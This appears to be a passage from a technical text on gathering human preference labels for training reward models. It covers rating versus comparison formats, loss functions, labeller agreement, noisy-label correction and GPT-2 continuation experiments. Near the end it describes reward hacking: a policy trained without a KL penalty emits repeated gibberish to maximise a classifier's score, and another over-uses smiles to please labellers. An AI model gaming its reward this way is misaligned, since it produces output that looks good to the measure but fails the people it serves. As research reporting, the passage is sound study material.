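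| Question | Tokens read | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 575 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Better of two | 650 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best of four | 800 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Full ranking of four | 800 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

Best of four can yield about 60% more information per token than a pair. The advantage is smaller when the prompt is short. With a 48-token story excerpt and 24-token continuations, a pair takes 96 tokens and best of four takes 144, so best of four yields only about a third more information per token.

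Real labels carry much less information than these limits because labellers make mistakes. If a labeller identifies the better of two summaries 75% of the time, each choice carries about 0.19 bits. If the same person finds the best of four 50% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, each choice carries about 0.21 bits, and best of four is slightly less efficient per token than the pair. At 60%, each choice carries about 0.40 bits, and best of four is clearly more efficient. Which format is more efficient therefore depends on how much harder it is to compare four texts than two.

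A predictable answer also carries less information. If one summary is so much better that anyone could predict the choice with 95% confidence, the choice carries only 0.29 bits on average, even if it is perfectly reliable. Ratings lose a lot of information this way. If nearly all of them are 7 or 8, a rating carries at most about one bit instead of 3.3, even if labellers make no mistakes.

### Pairs with a confidence scale

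Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, but asked more about each one. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they understood, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". This helped to expose ambiguities that people might miss once they had read the post. For example, the poster's own summary of the beach post begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could suggest that he is dating again after a break-up, although he has never been on a date.

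After reading the post, labellers marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly from most to least important:

- essence, meaning how well the summary represents the post
- clarity
- accuracy
- purpose, such as asking for advice if the post does
- conciseness
- style, which should match the post's

The researchers gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. They expected labellers to learn this from practice and feedback.

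The reward model's loss used only the winner of each comparison. The researchers used the confidence scale to choose which labels to test on. For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time, and they used only labels above that level when selecting reward models. They needed a separate threshold for each labeller, which suggests that people used the confidence scale differently, as they do other scales. For training, they also kept the less confident labels, which improved the reward model, though by less than the confident ones did.

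A separate task asked for ratings of single summaries from 1 to 7, on four qualities:

| Quality | What labellers judged | Meaning of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the summary is easy to understand on its own | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand |
| Accuracy | Whether its facts match the post | At least one substantial statement is missing from the post or contradicts it |
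| Coverage | Whether it includes the important information | At least one important piece of information is missing |
| Overall quality | How well it represents the post | It is acceptable but could be much better |

Written descriptions of scores 1, 4 and 7 give the numbers a shared meaning, which should reduce differences between labellers. On the accuracy scale, a summary containing any statement that was not in the post, however minor, could score at most 5. The researchers used these ratings to evaluate finished policies and trained the reward model on the pairs.

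One pair of summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues picked because it was hard to compare, shows the difference between the formats. In the source text, a woman planning her wedding is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law. She also worries about her bridesmaids. One summary covers both worries but wrongly claims that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law, so it misses the general point. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second. Ratings on the four qualities would have recorded what was wrong with each summary, while the choices show only that the labellers were split.

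### Rankings of four to nine

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Labellers saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and ranked all of them. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

These pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all of them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. A response ranked among nine appears in eight pairs, so it could affect eight separate updates, much as if the model had trained on it several times. The researchers fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them. The model then processed each response only once, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.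 With this averaging, a ranking of nine has the same total weight as a ranking of four, so the number of pairs exaggerates how much a long ranking adds.

The InstructGPT labellers also rated responses from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a response followed the instruction, made up facts or denigrated a protected group. The researchers had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but they dropped this question because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

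The researchers also changed what they told labellers to prioritise. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, since these were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on judgements with slightly different priorities from those used to evaluate the finished policy.

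### Degrees of preference

Meta's researchers chose pairs for the chatbot Llama 2-Chat (*Llama 2*, 2023), mainly because pairs let them cover the widest variety of prompts. Each labeller wrote a prompt and had to choose between two responses from different versions of the model. They then marked the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". The researchers collected over a million such comparisons.

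*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* gave labellers separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, since detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe. It also trained a separate reward model for each, which avoids some of the distortion that arises when labellers with different criteria contribute to a single score.

A reward model agrees with labellers more often when their preference is stronger. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness model agreed with the labeller on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the rest, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same reward model will therefore have a lower accuracy on a test set with more close pairs.

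Developers can also use the degree in training. Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m from the score gap, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed multiplying the ordinary loss by the degree instead:

scaled loss = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The value of m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose a labeller calls one response much better and the reward model already scores it 2 points higher. The gradient on each score is then 0.12 in magnitude under the ordinary loss, 0.36 under the scaled loss and 0.73 under the margin loss. If the gap grows to 4 points, these fall to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.27. The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well beyond the margin, while the scaled loss has the same effect as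 including this pair three times in the ordinary loss.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on the same pairs, using each loss in turn, and tested them on RewardBench. The models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, while the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Meta's researchers, however, had found that a margin improved their helpfulness model, especially on pairs with a clear winner. It is therefore unclear which loss is better in general, but both teams got some benefit from recording how strongly labellers preferred one text to the other.

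Asking labellers how strongly they prefer an option recovers some of the information that a plain choice leaves out. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users slightly prefer not to see the information and 20% strongly want it. If a developer kept every user's label, the ordinary loss would score omitting it 1.39 points higher than including it. The scaled loss, with a weight of 1 for slight preferences and 3 for strong ones, would reduce that lead to 0.29. A scale that stops at 3 can't represent users who gain ten times as much as the others lose.

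### One set of ratings, two losses

A developer who already has ratings can either train the reward model to predict them or turn them into pairs. Böhm, Gao and colleagues tried both in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They used 500 news articles with five summaries each. Five crowd workers had rated every summary as −1, 0 or 1 for overall quality, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

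For regression, they minimised the squared difference between the predicted and average ratings. For the pairwise loss, they turned the five ratings for each article into up to ten pairs, with the higher-rated summary as the winner. Pairs with equal ratings did not contribute to the loss.

They tested six network designs of their own and measured each in four ways, including its correlation with human ratings and how well it identified good summaries. The pairwise loss did better than regression in 20 of the 24 comparisons. For the best design, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505 with the pairwise loss and 0.487 with regression. The largest gains came with weaker designs. An older method based on hand-built features did slightly worse with the pairwise loss.

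Böhm and colleagues attribute the advantage of the pairwise loss to the fact that it trains the model directly to rank summaries. A regression model must also predict the overall level of the ratings for each article. If readers rate every summary of a confusing article low, the model has to predict those low ratings, even though this doesn't help it choose among the summaries.

Both losses used the same ratings, so this experiment compares ways of using labels. It doesn't show whether asking labellers for choices instead of ratings would have worked better.

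### Ratings and choices for the same responses

Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise preferences. Annotators rated two responses to a prompt on 5-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the responses on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers did not allow ties, hoping that annotators would look harder for differences, but annotators could reject both responses as invalid.

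When choosing between two responses with the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. They could not declare a tie, but in 22% of pairs their answers averaged out to roughly zero, meaning they had no clear preference overall. The researchers excluded these pairs from training.

Reward models trained on pairs did about as well as those trained on ratings, but only when the loss also used how strongly labellers preferred one response to the other. On RewardBench, the scaled loss, which uses this information, reached 92.7%, while the ordinary pairwise loss reached 91.5%. Regression reached 93.0% when trained on helpfulness ratings alone and 92.4% when trained on ratings of all five qualities.

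Training a model first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the pairs with the scaled loss worked slightly better still, reaching 93.7% accuracy. Using the ordinary or margin loss in the second stage did not improve on ratings alone. Moving the scaled-loss model's weights further in the direction they had changed during that stage raised accuracy to 94.1%, 1.1 points above ratings alone. Fang and colleagues' anchors similarly add judgements of single outputs to pairwise training.

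Regression and pairwise training also produce different kinds of score. A regression model learns a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can discard every response below 3. One of Wang and colleagues' pairwise models scored RewardBench responses between −33.5 and 2.7, and no particular value on that scale means that a response is good enough.

Ratings and choices matched closely in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the degree of preference. One possible reason is that annotators wanted their choice to fit the ratings they had given both responses just before choosing.

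### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and pairwise choices independently for the same chatbot responses. People rated each response from 1 to 7, and in a separate task chose the better of two responses or called them equal. Comparing the two responses' ratings gave the same result as the direct choice for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

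Most of the mismatches involve ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both gave a winner.

Some of the mismatch between ratings and choices is ordinary disagreement between people. In the same study, agreement between a fourth annotator's choices and the majority of three others was 62.7%, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. Agreement between ratings and choices, scored the same way, was about 63%. On these figures, switching from choices to ratings changed the result about as much as switching annotators did.

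Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators for their reasons and found that they paid attention to different things when rating responses than when comparing them. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the reverse, with denser responses doing better in ratings and accuracy mattering more in comparisons. The examples show that changing the format can change what people value, but they don't establish which format favours denser responses.

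The researchers then tested how the format affects training and evaluation. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using labels from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate over the chatbot's ordinary responses, in percentage points.

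| Reward model trained on | Gain when people chose between responses | Gain when people rated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each kind of training looks better under its own kind of evaluation, but the evidence is stronger for choices than for ratings. Training on choices led by 5.9 points when people evaluated by choosing, while training on ratings led by only 0.7 points when people evaluated by rating, a difference that could easily be chance with 553 prompts. The second row has a more practical lesson, which is that a developer who trained on choices and evaluated only with choices would have reported more than twice the gain measured by ratings.

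### Reasons in words

A rating or a choice leaves out the labeller's reasons, which matters when a text has several faults. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe the problems with a summary or to propose a correction. Two labellers may disagree about which problem is most serious but still agree that both problems are real, which would make it easier to tell an honest labeller from a careless one.

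Reasons also help researchers to check surprising labels. Stiennon and colleagues' labelling website gave labellers space to explain their ratings. When labellers rated lead-3 summaries of news articles above the reference summaries, the researchers examined the 20 cases out of 143 in which lead-3 was ahead by at least 3 points and found that the labellers' explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 reference summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article.

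Wang and colleagues tested whether written reasons also make better training data. Their annotators justified each choice in a few words or sentences. The researchers trained a language model to read a prompt and two responses, write a justification, and then name the better response. They compared this model with the same kind of model trained on less of the annotators' text.

| What the model learned to write | Accuracy on RewardBench |
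|---|---|
| Full justification, with up to three per pair | 88.1% |
| Only the closing statement of which response is better | 88.4% |
| Only the number of the better response | 90.0% |

Training the model to reproduce the annotators' reasons made it less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns why one response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating human explanations. Another possible cause is that most of the training goes towards reproducing a paragraph of the annotators' wording, while accuracy depends only on the last word or two. More explanations did help, since accuracy fell to 86.1% with only one justification per pair.

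This result comes from about 6,600 pairs with free-form comments, and the researchers warn that a larger dataset or more structured comments could change it. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same choices was 91.5% accurate, and even the model that wrote only a number was less accurate than that. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing two responses at once instead of scoring each separately.

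Writing justifications is also slow. Returning a score takes about as much computing as generating one token, while a written justification can take hundreds of tokens. This is a serious drawback during reinforcement learning, which may require millions of scores. Wang and colleagues think models that write justifications are more useful for helping people evaluate responses, because a person can read the explanation before deciding whether to accept the verdict.

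## How often labellers agree

Researchers have no objectively correct answer for which of two summaries is better, so they check how reliable their labels are by giving the same question to several people and counting how often they choose the same text. People can disagree because they were careless, because the question was hard, or because their tastes differ, and the agreement rate does not separate these causes.

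### The measurements of 2019 and 2020

Ziegler and colleagues had five different labellers answer 5% of all questions. They later sampled 100 of these, all about texts from the starting model, and two of the researchers answered each one. Every question had four options, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues had people compare two summaries at a time, so two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. They left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Most of their figures below come from pairs of summaries written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, because the researchers had labelled more of these pairs than of any other kind.

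The last column shows how far agreement rises above chance, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Task | People compared | Agreement | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, best of four (2019) | Labellers with each other | 38% | 17 |
| | Researcher with labeller | 44% | 25 |
| | Researchers with each other | 62% | 49 |
| Reddit summaries, best of four (2019) | Labellers with each other | 46% | 28 |
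| | Researcher with labeller | 38% | 17 |
| | Researchers with each other | 61% | 48 |
| Reddit summaries, pairs from the baseline (2020) | Labellers with each other | 69% | 37 |
| | Researcher with labeller | 77% | 54 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% | 46 |
| Reddit summaries, all training pairs (2020) | Labellers with each other | 72% | 44 |

The raw percentages from the two projects can't be compared directly, and correcting for chance only partly fixes this. The best of four texts is often close in quality to another, so best-of-four questions may be harder even after the correction. With that caveat, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while labellers agreed with researchers much more often in 2020.

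The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but its appendix gives the same figures as the agreement between labellers. The table follows the appendix, which has the full breakdown and margins of error.

Agreement also depends on which texts people compare. In 2020, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a baseline summary with the reference summary, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Labellers agreed on 70.8% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter baseline, but on only 60.4% of pairs from the finished policy of the same size, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A better policy writes fewer obviously bad summaries, which leaves labellers fewer clear differences to judge by. Labels collected late in a project may therefore be noisier than early ones, even if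 the labellers are just as careful.

### How the two projects checked their labellers

In 2019, Scale AI gave its freelancers hidden test questions that used texts from the starting model. At first nobody could tell them from real questions, but they began to look different as training changed the policy's writing. A freelancer could then, in principle, have been careful only on the test questions.

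The need for fast labels was a bigger problem. The policy trained while labellers worked, and training paused whenever labels fell behind schedule. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They had expected to need labels throughout training, so they required the same fast turnaround even in experiments that collected all their labels in advance.

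Checking labellers also took work that the reported label counts leave out. Scale threw away the work of people who failed, and the answers to test questions never entered the training data. For a short run, this extra work could easily exceed the labelling that was counted.

Stiennon and colleagues sent labellers large batches of work, which left time for checks between training runs. Before writing the instructions, they compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers. New labellers went through paid training, during which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked too slowly or agreed with the researchers too rarely did not continue.

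The researchers paid labellers by the hour, which removed one reason to rush. Labellers could discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes talk to a researcher by video. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they had differed from others. The researchers also dismissed the weakest performers.

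The researchers also checked whether the labellers' standards gradually changed. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries. Neither was being trained, so a change in how often labellers preferred the baseline would have suggested that their standards had shifted. The rate stayed roughly constant.

These measures took thousands of labeller hours and a lot of the researchers' time. It is unclear which mattered most, because the team changed the pay, training, turnaround and question format together. Part of the high agreement with researchers also comes from selection, since the researchers kept labellers partly for agreeing with them.

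### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between two labellers is lower than the accuracy of either. Suppose each pair of summaries has one right answer, and each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72, which gives p ≈ 0.83

So if two such labellers agree 72% of the time, each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

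p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92

This majority would agree with a fourth labeller of the same kind about 78% of the time. In a similar measurement, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on training pairs with enough repeated labels.

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult, which is clearly false. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reproduces two comparisons from the 2020 data that 22 people judged. In one, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In the other, both summaries were about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US, and the votes split 11 to 11. If everyone were right 83% of the time on every pair, an even split would occur about once in 3,500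 comparisons.

Voting helps less when pairs vary in difficulty. If every labeller answered 44% of pairs correctly and guessed at random on the same remaining 56%, two labellers would again agree 72% of the time. A majority of three would also agree with a fourth person only 72% of the time, because its answers on the harder pairs would still be random. The measured gain of 5 points rules out this extreme case but does not show how difficulty varies among the real pairs.

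### One label each, or several

Three labels can go to three different pairs of summaries or all to the same pair. The amount of reading is about the same either way, because each labeller has to read a post and two summaries.

If labellers are right 83% of the time and either summary is equally likely to be better, one label carries about 0.35 bits of information about which is better. Three labels carry about 1.04 bits in total if each is on a different pair, but about 0.69 bits if all three are on the same pair, or 0.61 if the developers keep only the majority label. Labelling different pairs also gives the reward model more posts to train on. For training, one label per pair is better under this simple model, as long as there are enough pairs to label.

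Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, and this is still common. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies how to learn the strength of preferences, starts from a dataset with four annotations per comparison and draws one at random for training, to imitate typical data collection. It uses the majority vote for testing, where a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as a mistake.

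*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in production, includes a direct test of how disagreement between labellers affects reward models. Three annotators judged each pair of responses sampled from user traffic. The researchers trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs, another on every individual label, and a third on one randomly drawn label per pair. The second and third models still performed strongly on a test set of unanimous pairs. Keeping only unanimous pairs also shrinks the training set, so this comparison measures the combined effect of cleaner labels and less data. The task was to predict which response people would find more engaging, and the researchers warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

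The loss function helps to explain why conflicting labels do so little harm. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a split between labellers shrinks the score gap, so a 4–3 vote for summary A leads to a target gap of only about 0.29. If the 4–3 split were replaced with a majority label, training would keep widening the gap as if all seven labellers had chosen A. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators as the training target to preserve minority views. But these shares are imprecise when there are few votes. With two labellers, the only possible shares are 0%, 50% and 100%.

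### Whether filtering helps

In experiments from 2020, discarding low-confidence labels generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labellers who agreed less with the others did not help either. A label that is right 60% of the time still moves the scores in the right direction more often than the wrong one. Removing labels also shrinks the dataset, so the 2020 result does not show whether easy pairs are better than the same number of hard ones.

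Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the comparisons in the 2020 data that had more than one label. One set had the highest agreement between labellers, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested the models on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

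They also checked how well each model's scores matched expert ratings of news summaries. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orderings.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

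Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is much worse than the other, and that a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. They suggest generating and labelling the easy pairs automatically so that people can focus on the hard ones.

The result is good evidence against training only on pairs that split people evenly. The evidence that a deliberate spread is better than a random sample is weaker. The two sets had similar distributions of agreement, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69, which suggests that much of the difference was due to chance. The spread also gave a better fine-tuned policy, but only on ROUGE, and the policy was a small model.

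*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the doubtful labels and corrects the loss instead. It uses yes-or-no labels on single responses. A separate network estimates the chance that each response's label has flipped from good to bad or from bad to good. The network learns these rates by matching the corrected labels to a small set of clean labels on similar responses.

Suppose a response's label flips 20% of the time in either direction. Let ℓ₁ be the loss if the true label is "good" and ℓ₀ the loss if it is "bad". When the observed label is "good", the corrected loss is

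(0.8 ℓ₁ − 0.2 ℓ₀) / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 ℓ₁ − 0.33 ℓ₀

When the observed label is "bad", the two losses swap places. If the response is truly good, the label is right 80% of the time, and averaging the two corrected losses with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives exactly ℓ₁. The effect of flipped labels therefore cancels out on average if the estimated flip rates are right. The correction becomes unstable as the flip rate approaches 50%. At 45%, the weights grow to 5.5 and −4.5, so a single label can change the model a lot.

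Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They set aside 5% of the labels as clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied by response. They then measured how much of the variation in unflipped test labels each model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than giving every response the average score.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
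|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching, which filters out suspect labels | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| Correction with one flip rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Correction with a separate rate for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Even filtering helped a little here, unlike in 2020. One likely reason is that the researchers created the noise by flipping labels that the dataset treated as correct, so there were wrong labels to remove. Many disagreements in the 2020 data came from pairs with no clear winner, and removing those pairs does not remove mistakes. The "clean" labels are the datasets' original labels, so they include any errors the annotators made. Nobody has yet shown that the correction works as well on natural disagreement, and Pan and colleagues leave extending it to pairwise comparisons for future work.

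The strongest case for careful selection comes from Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models. Using an earlier version of their data, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million available. It beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human annotation over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. But filtering has more to remove from a mixed pool. The public datasets in this one came from many sources with different standards, whereas the 2020 labels came from people whom one team had trained for one task.

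### Telling error from taste

Collecting more labels will average out disagreement caused by random error, but if people want different things, it will only measure the division more precisely. The agreement figures are a rough way to distinguish the two cases.

If labellers and researchers all aim at the same answer, and everyone who misses it chooses at random, then agreement between the two groups should equal the geometric mean of the agreement within each, measured on the above-chance scale. For sentiment in 2019, this predicts √(17 × 49) ≈ 29, and the measured value was 25, well within the margin of error. For Reddit summaries, it predicts 37, but the measured value was 17. In percentages, researchers and labellers should have agreed about 52% of the time but agreed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points.

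A gap that large is hard to explain by random error. The gap suggests that the labellers shared a standard for summaries that differed from the researchers' standard, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking whether the text was copied. More labels from the same people would have made the reward model better at predicting a standard the researchers did not intend.

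The same calculation predicts 41 for the baseline's pairs in 2020, and the measured value was 54. The labellers had learned the researchers' standard at least as well as random error alone would predict. However, the figure for agreement between researchers has a wide margin of error, and the pairs labelled by two researchers may have been harder than average.

Researchers in the 2020 project agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, compared with 65% to 80% otherwise. Much of their disagreement probably came from overlooked details or unsettled criteria, since discussion would be less likely to resolve a firm difference of taste. Some of the increase may also have come from people deferring to colleagues.

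Labellers can also disagree without either making a mistake. Pan and colleagues illustrate noisy labels with two responses to someone who needs support, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They describe both as appropriate, but treat practical help as the "true preference" and a choice of empathy as noise. Their method would then correct for people who wanted something else, so whoever supplies the clean set would decide which preference the reward model learns.

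Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgement to define a good summary, and considered this reasonable for the task. They advised against treating researchers' labels as the standard where people may disagree about what a model should do, and recommended hiring labellers from the groups the model will affect. Of the 21 labellers who answered their voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was over 60.

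A majority vote within one group does not show how another group would have voted. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority labels of two pools of annotators who had labelled the same items, and found that the label reversed on 29.8% of them. Some reversals would happen by chance. If each labeller were right 83% of the time, the majorities of two groups of three would differ on about 14% of pairs. This is only a rough guide to how much of the 29.8% is error, because the items and annotators were different from those of 2020.

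Despite these reversals, both pools ranked six language models in the same order. The same amount of disagreement would have had an 86% chance of changing a ranking of ten models. A ranking averages over many items, so reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. A reward model, however, trains on the individual verdicts, and for nearly a third of these items the choice of pool would have changed which response it was trained to score higher.

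## Training experiments on text continuation

Story continuation is a good task for measuring how many labels a reward model needs, because the texts are short and labellers judge one quality at a time. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, so that it wrote like them, then had it add 24 tokens, about a sentence, to short excerpts from the collection. To make judging easier, they chose excerpts that began and ended at a full stop and cut each continuation at a full stop too.

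### A classifier in place of the labeller

When people supply the labels, the true reward is unknown, so researchers can't measure how well the policy maximises it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore began with a simulated labeller. They trained a small network to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and defined a text's true reward as the network's log odds that the text is positive. A text with a 99% predicted probability of being positive has a reward of about 4.6. The simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest reward.

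They then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in two ways. Some policies received the classifier's score directly as their reward. Others were trained only with a reward model fitted to a limited number of the simulated labeller's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the second method raised the classifier's score nearly as much as the first. Early in training, the reward model sometimes sped up learning, as Christiano and colleagues had seen in 2017.

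A known reward also makes it possible to calculate the best policy for any given amount of drift from the starting model. As before, this policy is the starting model with each output reweighted by exp(r_s / β), where r_s is now the classifier's score. One can estimate its average reward without training anything. The researchers sampled a large number of continuations yᵢ from the starting model and gave those with high scores more weight:

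average reward of π* ≈ Σᵢ r_s(x, yᵢ) exp(r_s(x, yᵢ) / β) / Σᵢ exp(r_s(x, yᵢ) / β)

If the starting model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best policy has an average reward of 1/β and a KL divergence from the starting model of 1/(2β²), so its average reward is √(2 × KL). A KL divergence of 8 nats, the target in the simulated runs, therefore raises the average reward by 4 standard deviations, and doubling that gain would take 32 nats.

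The main training runs lasted 2 million continuations. At that point, the trained policies still got clearly less reward than the best policy with the same drift. Much longer training closed most of the gap, so the policy training limited the results regardless of the number of labels. "Nearly as good as direct training" therefore means nearly as good as a policy that was probably not optimal.

The estimate works only when the policy stays fairly close to the starting model. At a distance of 8 nats, the policy concentrates on outputs that make up very roughly one in 3,000 of the starting model's samples, so it is easy to draw enough samples to include some of them. At 20 nats, such outputs make up about one in 500 million.

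In all the printed samples from training without the KL penalty, the policy continued the excerpt with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such texts an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. With a bonus for varied output, the policy produced more varied text, but it was still gibberish. The policy was maximising the classifier that defined the true reward, so labelling errors did not cause the problem. The classifier had learned from product reviews, and its scores meant little for text that no reviewer would write.

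### Human labellers and 5,000 choices

In the human experiments, the researchers adjusted β throughout training to hold the drift near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. They raised β by up to 2% per batch when the policy had drifted too far and lowered it when the policy had not drifted far enough.

Each comparison between two models used 1,024 test excerpts. For each excerpt, three labellers saw two continuations from each model, in random order, and each picked the best of the four. The model with at least two votes won the excerpt. The table gives the share of excerpts won by the policy trained on 5,000 offline labels, which cover only the starting model's continuations.

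| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 88% | 86% |
| A policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | no comparison |
| A policy trained on 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| A policy trained on 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

Policies trained on 10,000 labels also did about as well. Results worsened only below 5,000 labels, and the evidence for that is unclear. The descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 labels did badly, but the researchers attributed this to chance in the reinforcement learning. They considered 2,500 labels enough for sentiment.

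With 1,024 excerpts, the random choice of excerpts alone can move a win rate near 50% by about 3 points either way, so the last two rows are compatible with no difference. Random variation between repeated training runs is a bigger source of uncertainty. The researchers had no estimate of this variation, so they left error bars off their chart.

Majority voting also makes a lead look larger. If each labeller independently preferred the trained policy on 78% of excerpts, a majority of three labellers would prefer it on about 88%. By the same calculation, the 77% in the table for the policy trained on the review classifier corresponds to about 69% of individual choices.

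According to OpenAI, the same labellers made the choices used to train the policies and judged the finished policies. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the policy learned to please these labellers, but it would be just as high if they had relied on a poor rule of thumb.

For the sentiment task, the researchers chose three excerpts at random and printed three continuations from each model. Seven of the nine continuations from the human-trained policy mention somebody smiling, compared with none of the nine from the untuned model. For an excerpt in which a character complains that someone has no backbone, one human-trained continuation praises a man's smile, sense of humour and family. Labellers asked for happy text could reasonably choose each of these continuations. So many smiles would soon become tiresome, but labellers don't see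 the repetition when they judge one excerpt at a time.

The policy trained on the review classifier has a different fault, which is that some of its continuations sound like customer reviews. One is about loving "this whole room", and another recommends a story and urges the listener to read it again. The classifier had learned what makes a review positive, while the labellers were looking for happy moments in fiction. This mismatch may explain why they chose the policy trained on human labels for 77% of excerpts.

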